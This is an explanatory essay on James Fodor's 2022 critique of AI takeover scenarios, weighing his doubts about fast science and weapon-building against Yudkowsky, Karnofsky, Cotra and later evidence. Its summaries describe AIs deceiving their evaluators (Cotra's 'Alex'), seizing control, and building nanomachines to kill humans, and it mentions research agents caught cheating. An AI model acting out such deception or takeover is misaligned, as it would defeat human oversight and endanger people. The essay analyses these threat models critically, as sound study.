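# James Fodor's "A critique of AI takeover scenarios" (2022)

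## What is the essay, whom was it answering, and did it win a prize?

"A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios" is a short essay that James Fodor posted on 31 August 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). Effective altruists try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them count AI takeover among the worst dangers of this century. By takeover they mean that AI systems gain control of the world's resources and humans cannot regain it. Fodor thought that the people warning about a takeover had said too little about how it would happen. He entered the essay in a contest for criticism of the movement. The essay did not win a prize, though one judge later singled it out for praise.

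Fodor describes himself as a longtime student and EA organiser from Melbourne, so he was criticising EA from inside. He argues that much EA discussion of takeover is "highly superficial" about practical obstacles. He asks whether adding intelligence would really make science go much faster, how an AI would get new weapons designed and built, and how it would get large numbers of people to work for it. These questions all bear on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a lead so large that nobody can stop its holder from doing as it wishes. Fodor notes that the case for working on AI safety depends heavily on some AI gaining such an advantage, but he thinks EA writers had given this less thought than the date of AI's arrival or the value of future lives.

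Fodor claims that the writers skipped some questions, and that honest answers to them would make a takeover slow or unlikely. He can support the first claim by quoting the writers, and he often does. The second needs much more support, and he varies in how strongly he argues it. He says outright that he does not find the scenarios involving weapons very credible. But he allows that none of the problems with winning human cooperation is necessarily impossible to overcome, and he ends by asking for detailed research.

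### The 2018 series

Fodor had already posted a five-part critique of Bostrom's book in December 2018. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) begins by restating Bostrom's case as a series of premises. Someone will probably build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, within decades or centuries. Some such agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. It will then probably capture most of the resources in the reachable universe and put them to uses at odds with human values. Three further premises lead to the conclusion that the EA movement should spend a large share of its money and talent on AI safety. The 2022 essay disputes only one step in this argument, the step to a decisive strategic advantage.

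Fodor's main criticism in 2018 was that Bostrom used "intelligence" in three senses and switched between them to suit his argument: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity similar to IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

The argument for runaway self-improvement uses "intelligence" in two senses. Building AI is a cognitive task, so a machine that beats humans at all cognitive tasks will also be better at building AI. This step uses the broad sense, which covers many abilities. The next step is that the machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level. The equation for this is dI/dt = kI, where I is intelligence and k is a constant, and its solution is exponential growth. But the equation requires I to be a single quantity. Fodor argued that if intelligence is a bundle of separate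 abilities, there is no such quantity, and no reason to expect one general way of increasing them all.

A reader replied under the post that the single quantity was a red herring, because an AI could improve on several variables at once. That seems right, since abilities that each help to improve the others can grow exponentially together, and the equation then has more than one variable. But the reply does not settle whether AI abilities do help one another in this way, or whether one slow ability would hold back the rest.

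### Three posts from the summer of 2022

For the contest, Fodor turned from the book to recent posts on the Forum. He says he had wanted to write something more comprehensive but ran short of time and settled on three authors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. The post is a long numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Most of the entries concern the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, especially when a failed attempt leaves nobody alive to try again. Near the beginning, he briefly describes a takeover in which an AI orders proteins from laboratories over the internet, gets an unwitting person to mix them, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill all humans.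 He calls this his "lower-bound model" because he thinks a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He wrote "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", also in June, for readers who could not picture software beating humanity in a fight. He deliberately assumed less than Yudkowsky, supposing only that AIs are about as capable as people, and said explicitly that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. He argued that because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, whoever trains the first human-level AI will already own enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies. That many AIs could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and acquire property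 where nobody could switch them off.

The third post, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, came out in July under the title "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". Cotra imagines a company that trains one model, which she names Alex, on a very wide range of tasks and rewards it when human evaluators approve of the results. Alex would do best by deceiving the evaluators whenever that earned a higher rating. In her scenario, once the company sets many copies of Alex to work on research, events move too fast for people to follow, and the copies have the motive and opportunity to take control. Alex is an example of what Karnofsky had earlier named PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), an AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

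Of the three writers, only Karnofsky was mainly trying to show that AIs could win. Yudkowsky and Cotra write mostly about why an AI might want to. That partly excuses the lack of detail Fodor complains about, since nobody covers every step of an argument at equal length. It also supports his complaint, because both writers move quickly past the claim that AIs could win, as though few readers would doubt it.

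Other readers doubted it too. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay on AI risk, has a section headed "How easy is it to take over the world?" and separate appendices replying to Cotra and Karnofsky. Its author considers the risk worth taking seriously, and thinks the science-fiction elements in the usual stories are a common reason people don't take it seriously.

### One word for several kinds of AI

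The three posts assume AIs with quite different abilities. Karnofsky's scenario requires a great many AIs of roughly human ability. Cotra describes copies of an AI called Alex, which have flexible, general research skills and process information many times faster than a person. She compares their arrival to increasing the world's top-tier talent by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky describes an AI well beyond any human, able to learn from less evidence than a human would need.

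Fodor refers to all of them as "AGI", which he defines as "a highly cognitively sophisticated agent". He knows that the authors differ. In an appendix, he gives a passage from each and says that the precise details are not vital for his purpose.

The differences among Karnofsky, Cotra and Yudkowsky matter more than Fodor allows, because an objection can be good against one of them and irrelevant to another. His doubt that more researchers mean faster science applies directly to Karnofsky and Cotra, whose AIs owe much of their power to numbers, but less to Yudkowsky, who relies on the quality of a single mind. His doubt about building a nanofactory applies more to Yudkowsky, whose illustration depends on one, than to Karnofsky, who mentions bioweapons, military robots and hacking, and could lose any one of these without losing his argument. Fodor also complains that nobody explains where an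 AI's social skills would come from. Karnofsky has a partial answer, since AIs with roughly human abilities would have roughly human social abilities too, though these may not be enough for a takeover.

This is an odd slip for Fodor, who in 2018 had faulted Bostrom for using one word in several senses. It also leaves his own position unclear. Bostrom had listed six "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligence would acquire, among them social manipulation, hacking and technology research. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor rated it "highly likely" that an AI would have all of them if it already exceeded humans in essentially every cognitive ability. If it was skilled only at prediction and planning, he rated this "highly unlikely". By 2022 he was objecting that writers simply define an AGI as socially skilled. The objection is fair if "AGI" means a very good planner. But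 if it means a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is one of the definitions in the appendix, Fodor had granted in 2018 that it would very likely have social skills.

One of the people in the appendix wrote in to correct it. Joseph Carlsmith was the author of a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its long-term future. The passage that Fodor had used as Carlsmith's definition of AI is in fact about how easily an AI could get hold of computing power. Carlsmith explained in a comment that he was concerned with systems that have three properties:

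- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and their surroundings.

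The correction matters because Carlsmith writes "some set of tasks", so a system could meet his definition by being good at engineering and strategy, even if it were poor at persuasion. Fodor accuses many writers of building social skill into the definition, but Carlsmith does not do this.

The mix-up is a pity, because Carlsmith was the writer Fodor most approved of. In his conclusion, Fodor refers readers to section 6.3.1 of Carlsmith's "excellent" report for a fuller treatment of the same questions. Carlsmith had split the case for worry into six premises and given each a probability. They run from the feasibility of building powerful planning systems to the claim that losing control to them would be an existential catastrophe. Fodor's questions concern the fifth premise, that misaligned systems seeking power would go on to disempower humanity altogether. Carlsmith took the practical obstacles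 seriously but still put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent when he published the report in April 2021, and had raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

Fodor does not address the other premises. He does not ask whether AIs would have bad goals, the subject of most of Yudkowsky's and Cotra's posts and one he had discussed himself in the 2018 series. He also does not discuss when AGI will arrive, or whether the many AI copies in Karnofsky's and Cotra's stories would cooperate with one another. He might have raised cooperation as a practical gap, since a divided population of AIs would have a much harder time defeating anyone.

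### The contest

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) organised the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. Red teaming means looking for the strongest reasonable case against a plan or idea, whatever one's own view of it. They believed that the effective altruism movement was getting less good criticism than it needed, partly because careful fact-checking earns little recognition, and they feared that the movement would come to defer to its leaders as it grew. They planned to award $100,000 from a regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Entries were due by the end of 1 September 2022, and Fodor submitted his about a day and a half before the deadline.

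The judges were to consider how much a piece had changed their minds about something important. Vaintrob and colleagues also said they hoped for work that was critical, important, constructive, open about its methods and confidence, aware of existing replies, novel, and focused on particular texts or claims. Fodor's essay does well on focus but less well on awareness of existing replies, since he recommends Carlsmith's section without saying what Carlsmith concluded there. His practical recommendation that the community begin detailed research is also rather general.

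People sent in 341 entries. The panel disqualified about 45, usually because they were written before the March cutoff, and picked roughly 60 finalists, whose names it never published. It gave $120,000 to 31 entries. There were three top prizes (one for a pair of posts by the same author), seven prizes of $5,000 and twenty honourable mentions of $1,000.

Fodor's essay is not among the 31 winners. It may have been a finalist, but there is no public record either way. The panel published its opinions of the winners only, so any explanation of why the essay did not win is guesswork.

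The result is also weak evidence about the essay's quality. Every entry received at least two votes, and the panellists cast nearly 800 in all, a little over two per entry. Two or three people's opinions will therefore have decided most cases. The organisers said that several panellists had learned something important from posts that won no prize.

The AI entry that did win a top prize better shows what the panel valued. Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for a review of Cotra's earlier "Biological Anchors" report, in which Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra compared the computing power needed to train such a system with biological yardsticks, including the human brain and the whole course of evolution. Lin explained the method in plain terms, then gave reasons to doubt that the AI designs of the time would scale up to AGI. She also questioned the use of evolution as an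 upper bound on the computing power required. For the bound to hold, researchers would need a space of possible designs that contained a workable one and that they could search efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a space.

The judges liked Lin's choice of target, a standard reference for people planning around AI. They praised her for writing clearly about a difficult technical subject and for being frank about her uncertainties and confusions. They also thought her criticisms addressed the core of the report, but that she gave little help to people who have to make decisions before the arguments are complete.

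Lin and Fodor were both sceptical of Cotra's work and asked for gaps in it to be filled. Lin traced the reasoning of a single report to the assumption it most depended on, while Fodor covered three authors and three large subjects in an essay the Forum lists as a twelve-minute read. Depth may have made the difference. The subject probably did not, judging by the panel's interest in AI. It also gave $5,000 to Haydn Belfield for an essay on how well-meaning people can talk themselves into an arms race. However, no public winner dealt with how an AI would take over.

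### A judge's praise and four comments

After the results came out, one of the judges posted a list of personal favourites in the comments that included Fodor's essay. The judge was almost certainly Tan Zhi Xuan, then a PhD student in AI at MIT. The judge mentions having served on the board of an EA organisation other than the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Vaintrob and colleagues list Xuan as a board member of EA Singapore. The judge shared Fodor's scepticism and wrote that the takeover stories so far had often seemed "way too quick and subjective in their reasoning".

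This was the view of one judge, who had read far fewer entries than the busiest panellists and described themselves as in a minority within EA, as a leftist and a non-consequentialist (someone who does not judge acts by their results alone). The judge said that another entry, on demographics and power in the movement, "should have gotten a prize", but did not say the same of Fodor's. A second panellist posted a list of entries worth highlighting, which included some that had narrowly missed a prize. Fodor's essay is not on that list, which the panellist said was incomplete.

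The essay had a modest reception on the Forum. By June 2026 it had four comments and 53 points, the site's tally of readers' votes. No part of the 2018 series scored above 22, but Fodor's November 2022 post on what the collapse of FTX revealed about governance in the movement reached 453. He has continued to write sceptically about AI, most recently in April 2026.

Carlsmith's correction was one of the four comments on the essay, none of which Fodor answered. Another reader agreed that an AI would find it hard to develop major new technology in secret, but thought Fodor overstated the obstacles to faster science. A third suggested that good enough physical simulations could replace many experiments. The first commenter wrote the longest reply, which went through the essay passage by passage and strongly disagreed with its conclusions.

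The first commenter, however, largely agreed with Fodor about the state of the literature. The commenter wrote that there is a science of war, a science of winning elections, and a few books on seizing power in a dictatorship, but that nobody had yet made a general study of how agents build influence among other agents and achieve large aims over long periods.

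## Would more intelligence make science much faster?

Karnofsky and Cotra both describe AIs doing research that leads to more and better AIs, which then do still more research. Fodor first challenges an assumption he thinks they make in describing this loop, that the pace of science depends mainly on how many people work on it and how clever they are. If that is wrong, an AI working with a huge number of its own copies might still learn about nature only somewhat faster than people do, and would struggle to get far ahead of them.

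Fodor's main evidence is that scientific progress has not obviously sped up, and by some measures has slowed, despite an enormous growth in research. He says the number of academic articles published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, and that funding and staff have also increased. He adds that larger civilisations have not reliably done better science than smaller ones. He sees no great change in population that explains the end of the Islamic Golden Age or the start of the Scientific Revolution in Europe, so he gives more weight to social, political and economic institutions, which nobody understands very well.

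Fodor also thinks that scientists in many fields are held back because their instruments can't collect enough good data. New ideas also need older ones to build on. Researchers have often made the same breakthrough independently at around the same time. He takes this to mean that once the groundwork exists, there are already enough researchers to find the next idea, so adding more would not bring it much sooner.

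Fodor accepts that an AGI might speed up science somewhat, but he expects this to take considerable time and to require reshaping human societies and economies. An AI able to do that would already have much of the control it was supposed to gain through research.

### Papers and progress

A hundredfold rise over seventy years is about 6.8 per cent a year, or a doubling every ten and a half years. Bibliometric studies have found both faster and slower growth. Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz estimated in 2015 that the scientific literature had grown by 8 to 9 per cent a year from the period between the world wars to 2010. They counted works cited by later papers, which probably exaggerates recent growth because researchers tend to cite recent work. In 2021, they and Robin Haunschild used publication counts from four databases and found average growth of 4.1 per cent a year, but that average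 covers the whole history of modern science, including slow early periods. Growth of 4.1 per cent a year for seventy years gives a seventeenfold increase, and 8 per cent gives more than two hundredfold. Fodor's figure is therefore possible, though perhaps high, and his argument would be nearly as strong with a seventeenfold increase.

His inference from it is much less secure. Progress can stay steady while effort rises because the extra effort achieves little, or because it achieves a lot while the remaining problems get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued for the second explanation in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They treated the rate of progress as research effort multiplied by research productivity, and found productivity falling in one field after another.

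Computer chips are the best-known case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about runaway AI, uses Bloom's figures to report that chipmakers' research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. They kept the doublings going by putting in vastly more labour and money. This added effort mattered even though the pace of doubling stayed steady. On Bloom's account, a doubling at 2014's level of difficulty would have taken about 36 years with the 1971 level of effort.

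The two explanations imply very different results from a sudden jump in effort. Suppose effort in chip research rose a hundredfold overnight and stayed there, with no other bottlenecks. In Bloom's figures, research productivity halved about once for every five doublings of chip density. At that rate, the next ten doublings would take around five months instead of twenty years, and the pace would keep falling afterwards. This is far too generous as a forecast because it ignores the time needed to build and test a chip. But Fodor's evidence of seventy years of rising effort and steady progress doesn't rule out a speedup like this, and it is compatible with Cotra's claim that AI could "pack decades of innovation into months".

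Thorstad himself draws a sceptical conclusion from the same data. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and says an AI would be fishing in the same pond. Even a slow fall in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. However, he is arguing against machines that exceed humans as far as humans exceed mice, a much larger gap than Karnofsky's scenario requires. He accepts that the problem may not be severe for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

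Fodor's historical examples don't support his argument much either. A civilisation's total population is a poor measure of its number of researchers, which has usually been tiny. His point about simultaneous discoveries is better. The first commenter found it quite plausible, but replied that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than humans, and so would accumulate ideas faster too. The groundwork for a discovery is largely earlier discoveries, so some ideas have to come before others, but the number of years between them isn't fixed.

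The first commenter also offered two pieces of evidence that effort matters. One was the experience curve: a product's cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each time the total amount ever made doubles. This partly supports Fodor, because the curve describes what happens as people make more of a product, and he says later in the essay that engineers learn by doing. The other was AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It can spare biologists much laboratory work, although DeepMind trained it on protein shapes that biologists had spent decades working out by experiment.

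### AlphaZero

Yudkowsky had a different reason for expecting rapid progress. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and he noted that it passed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day. Fodor calls the comparison highly misleading, partly because that day of training followed a much longer period of development. Go is also a closed game in which both players see the whole board and the rules determine who has won, while scientists face many unknowns and have no clear test of success. Fodor doubts that an artificial scientist could "research against itself".

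The first commenter had a good answer to the point about development time. AI researchers might spend many years building systems that get gradually better at research, until one training run, perhaps lasting a year, produces a system better than the best human scientists. People who worry about takeover already expect this and worry about what happens next. On the second point, the commenter agreed that the same sort of self-play would not work in the real world. But an AI can become superhuman without it, for instance by learning from records of what human experts did.

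AlphaZero could learn Go in a day because the result of each game was available immediately and with almost no effort. Whether more intelligence would make a given science much faster depends a great deal on how closely that science resembles Go in this respect.

### Thinking time and experiment time

Another commenter thought Fodor had defined science too narrowly. The commenter said that people who expect a speed-up assume AI would also help gather evidence and build tools.

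As an illustration, take a project that lasts 100 days, of which 60 go on thinking (reading, planning, analysing, writing) and 40 on experiments.

| What the AI changes | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 40.6 | about 2.5 times |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Thinking is 100 times faster, and better planning halves the experiments | 20.6 | about 4.9 times |
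| Thinking is 100 times faster, and experiments take a tenth of the time | 4.6 | about 22 times |

If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), because the rest of the work is a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process. Thorstad applies the same reasoning to computer programs. If nine-tenths of a program's steps can run faster and the rest can't, the program can become at most ten times faster.

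The first two rows of the table support Fodor, because once thinking is 100 times faster, speeding it up further gains almost nothing. The last two rows support his critics, because almost all the remaining gain comes from shortening the experiments, which an AI might do by choosing them better or running more side by side. The share of time spent on experiments also differs between fields. A mathematician may do no experiments, while a biologist can spend months waiting for animals to age.

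Even a fivefold speed-up would be a very large change, because a decade's work would take two years. Whether it would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on whether rivals had the same AIs.

### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

Mathematics comes close to a test of what extra thinking can do by itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

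The technology blog Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) identifies the author as Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher at Coefficient Giving, and gives more of his figures. AIs, alone or with human partners, resolved 88 of the 95 top-300 problems that were resolved in 2026. By Binder's figures, the last six months brought about as much progress as 25 years at the earlier rate, a speedup of roughly fifty times. Counting famous problems is a crude way to measure progress in mathematics, since much of a mathematician's work is finding good questions and definitions, but the error would have to be very large for there to have been little or no speedup.

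The computing was also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release, in which an unreleased model produced full or partial results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

All this counts against Fodor's argument about conceptual groundwork, at least in mathematics. Very able people had been stuck on some of these problems for decades, which on his account suggests that some necessary idea did not yet exist. But the AIs either combined existing ideas that nobody had combined before or came up with new ones, and in both cases the problems had needed more thought.

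The October results don't weaken Fodor's argument about data and instruments, because mathematicians hardly need either. Mathematics is also unusually like Go, in that a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct. A proof doesn't by itself give anyone power over the physical world. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of the results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

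AI research matters more for the feedback loop, and it does involve experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to two days and could see one another's results.

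For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

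The contest favoured the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result less as a direct comparison than as a reason to have agents search for promising methods and humans refine them.

Even so, the agents did something close to what Fodor thought impossible. They proposed ideas, tested them and improved on them without human intervention, because people had already supplied an automatic score. The range of ideas they tried did not widen as their scores rose, which looks more like steady refinement than a series of conceptual breakthroughs. Training time was also a bottleneck. At half an hour per attempt, an agent can make fewer than a hundred attempts one after another in two days, however fast it thinks.

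An AI that gets very good at this kind of research might not get good at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AIs improve at what they can practise, and that most tasks have plenty of text written about them but no record of the work itself. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. AIs shut in a data centre could raise their test scores without becoming better at curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company. This argument explains Fodor's remark about a scientist researching against itself, which Fodor left unexplained in 2022.

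But the argument implies a delay. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects AIs to get the practice they need as companies use them throughout the economy. An AI in charge of a working laboratory would also get practice, at whatever speed the laboratory runs.

### Fodor's case against language models

In 2022 Fodor asked what a highly capable AI could achieve with its intelligence. By 2025 he was mostly arguing that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, were less intelligent than their test results suggested.

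Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, criticises benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report progress, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to do well on the tests. On one set of physics questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 65 per cent on public questions to 26 per cent on newly generated ones. He also cites studies in which small changes to a problem caused models to make mistakes. In one, adding irrelevant information to arithmetic questions lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points, although OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model trained to work through problems in steps, lost only 17. Fodor concludes that models learn superficial patterns rather than the structure of a problem, and he sees strong reasons to doubt that reasoning models have substantially fixed this.

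Fodor used these arguments again in May 2025 in his post "Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030". It was partly a reply to "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They had argued that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. They concluded that once AI's share rivals the human share, combined human and AI research effort will grow much faster, and technology will advance much faster as a result.

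Fodor objected that the comparison was unfair because it counts yearly improvements in AI's hardware and software but not improvements in human researchers' tools. That is a reasonable objection to the figure of 500, but even with a much smaller ratio, AI's contribution would still grow far faster than the human one. He also pointed out that the evidence for a self-sustaining loop in software came from four narrow areas, with only ten years of data for one and four for another.

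One of the two authors replied and conceded a good deal. They gave the software loop a chance of perhaps 40 per cent, agreed that benchmarks need not predict usefulness, and raised the bottleneck unprompted, noting that making a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster makes the researcher at most 25 per cent faster. But they still argued that AI could speed up technology greatly without being superhuman at everything, provided that its contribution to research reached some kind of parity with that of humans. Fodor's doubts about "genuine" reasoning do little to weaken that claim, which depends on how much useful work the AI does.

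Later events also count against those doubts. In the same post, Fodor cited a new mathematics test on which one model scored 25 per cent and all the others less than 5. Two months later, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fodor also wrote that he knew of no case of language models significantly accelerating any part of scientific research. That may have been fair at the time, but by the end of 2026 it was out of date for mathematics.

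Some of his specific objections have also had answers since. In *Line Goes Up?* he complained that FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, checks only a final number, which a model might reach by clever guessing. Guessing won't produce a complete proof that a computer can check line by line, and Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results included such a proof. He also complained that models could raise their scores on a test of AI research skills by trying many slight variations. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by testing the agents' methods on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held up. Fodor was right about the danger, though. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and the monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs.

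Fodor returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Against Credulous AI Hype*, in which he urges readers to treat companies' announcements as advertising. The article is strongest where he checks a particular number. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had fully exploited flaws in a test version of the Firefox browser in 72 per cent of attempts, but the figure fell to 4.4 per cent when Anthropic removed two bugs that Firefox's developers had already fixed.

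His broader conclusion has held up less well. He suspected that AI might come to perform "any task with known solutions" without this implying a leap to superintelligence. Within about eight months, AIs had helped to resolve dozens of famous problems that had no known solution. AI is therefore no longer limited in the way he described, though this doesn't prove that such a leap is coming.

A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* said that prominent researchers had confidently announced fundamental limits of language models since the models first appeared, without much success. The commenter could not tell what research would persuade Fodor that the excitement was reasonable. His 2022 essay suggests that he might be persuaded by a large, sustained speed-up in a science that depends on slow physical experiments. Neither the proofs nor the half-hour training runs are evidence of such a speed-up.

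## Could an AI quickly build weapons that defeat humanity?

Fodor's second argument is that developing new technology takes slow physical work as well as intelligence. He is responding to writers on takeover, who often imagine an AI developing a decisive weapon within months. He argues that makers of new technology need precision factories, particular raw materials, experimental data and repeated rounds of testing. They also need learning-by-doing, the practical know-how that people gain only by making or operating something repeatedly.

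Fodor cites large engineering projects that took many years. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Chip plants cost billions of dollars, and a chip takes years to go from design to manufacture. Fodor concludes that an AGI would also need years to build the molecule-sized factory in Yudkowsky's 2022 illustration, and that doing so in secret would be even harder because of the equipment, materials and skilled people involved.

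Nobody yet knows how to make the most exotic weapons in these takeover scenarios, and Fodor thinks it would take years of laboratory research to find out. He compares this to drug development, where companies spend years on trials. An AI that ignored safety could skip some of that work, but it would still need evidence that its weapon would succeed the first time.

The fighter and the carrier are poor guides to how fast a project can move, since both were peacetime projects with long delays. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in 1945, although nobody had built one before. Moderna began human trials of its Covid vaccine in March 2020, about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Both efforts depended on existing industry and years of earlier research, as Fodor would expect, but they moved far faster than the projects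 he cites.

### The speedrunner

The first commenter accepted that humans would need many years to build such a factory, but thought this was weak evidence of how long a superintelligence would take. Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, are usually much quicker than good ordinary players, even without exploiting bugs. Engineers also build a familiar thing faster than they build the first of its kind. The commenter concluded that someone very clever who knows what to do can do it much sooner.

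The analogy is flawed because speedrunners are fast largely through learning-by-doing, having played the same game hundreds of times. An AI designing a new kind of factory would be doing something nobody had done before, and the commenter needs a reason to think that intelligence can make up for the missing practice.

The two sides' forecasts are closer than their tone suggests. The commenter expected it to take "somewhere between a day and five years" to get from roughly human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots, and guessed that Fodor might say 3 to 10 years. Fodor gave no figure beyond "years". The two ranges overlap between three and five years, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the change could happen faster than that. If it takes a day, nobody can respond, but in three years governments could notice and rival AI developers could catch up.

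### Thinking instead of experimenting

The commenter reasoned that intelligence and experiment can partly substitute for each other. A superintelligence could start with a million hypotheses that fit everything already known, then choose the experiments that would distinguish between them fastest.

A perfect yes-or-no experiment eliminates half the remaining hypotheses, so twenty of them can pick out one hypothesis from a million (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). If the AI can plan all twenty in advance, it can run them in parallel and finish in the time one takes. But if the hypotheses are equally likely, no amount of thinking will reliably identify the right one with fewer than twenty experiments. Each experiment also takes as long as the process it measures, and real experiments, especially in biology, seldom divide the possibilities so neatly.

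Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a similar case in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that even a civilisation of very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but they expect it would try to shorten the wait. It could reinterpret old data, find quicker tests, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

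Their historical examples are less convincing than the general argument. They point out that the Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods and equipment. That shortened the schedule by only 13 per cent, and the better equipment came from engineers with long experience of building and using such machines. They also note that space probes are too expensive for trial and error, so engineers design them very carefully beforehand. But those engineers still test components on the ground and learn from earlier missions, including failures such as NASA's first six Ranger missions to the Moon.

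The best example in If Anyone Builds It of thought succeeding with little data is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers did not test the theory on new data until 1919, more than three years after he completed it, but the book argues that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But this was an unusually favourable case, since a few equations describe gravity and planets move very regularly. A living body has thousands of interacting parts, and existing measurements leave far more room for error.

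The reader who hoped to replace many experiments with simulations pointed out that scientists often know the physical laws governing a microscopic system and struggle only to approximate them well. The reader thought that academia and industry gave people little incentive to build broadly useful simulators, and that neural networks had already had some success at imitating physical systems. Fodor had written that limited data and computing power would prevent an AI from relying on simulation for everything. Both can be right, because simulation could replace many experiments in chemistry and materials science but still leave the ones that check whether the simulator is accurate.

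### A drug found with AI

A current drug trial shows how physical delays can persist after AI has sped up the thinking. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found and designed with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last large test before approval. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs.

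Insilico Medicine has used AI to go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. But its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said at a briefing that after that stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

The company identified the drug's biological target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly eleven years later. Even if the search for a candidate took the full 18 months, eliminating it would shorten the whole process by only about 14 per cent, which is the same bottleneck effect described in the previous section.

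But biology accounts for only part of the remaining wait. On the schedule in Proffitt, the last four years divide up roughly like this:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients at about 50 sites | 26 months |
| Treating and observing the last patient | 12 months |
| Analysis, application and the regulator's decision | 10 months |

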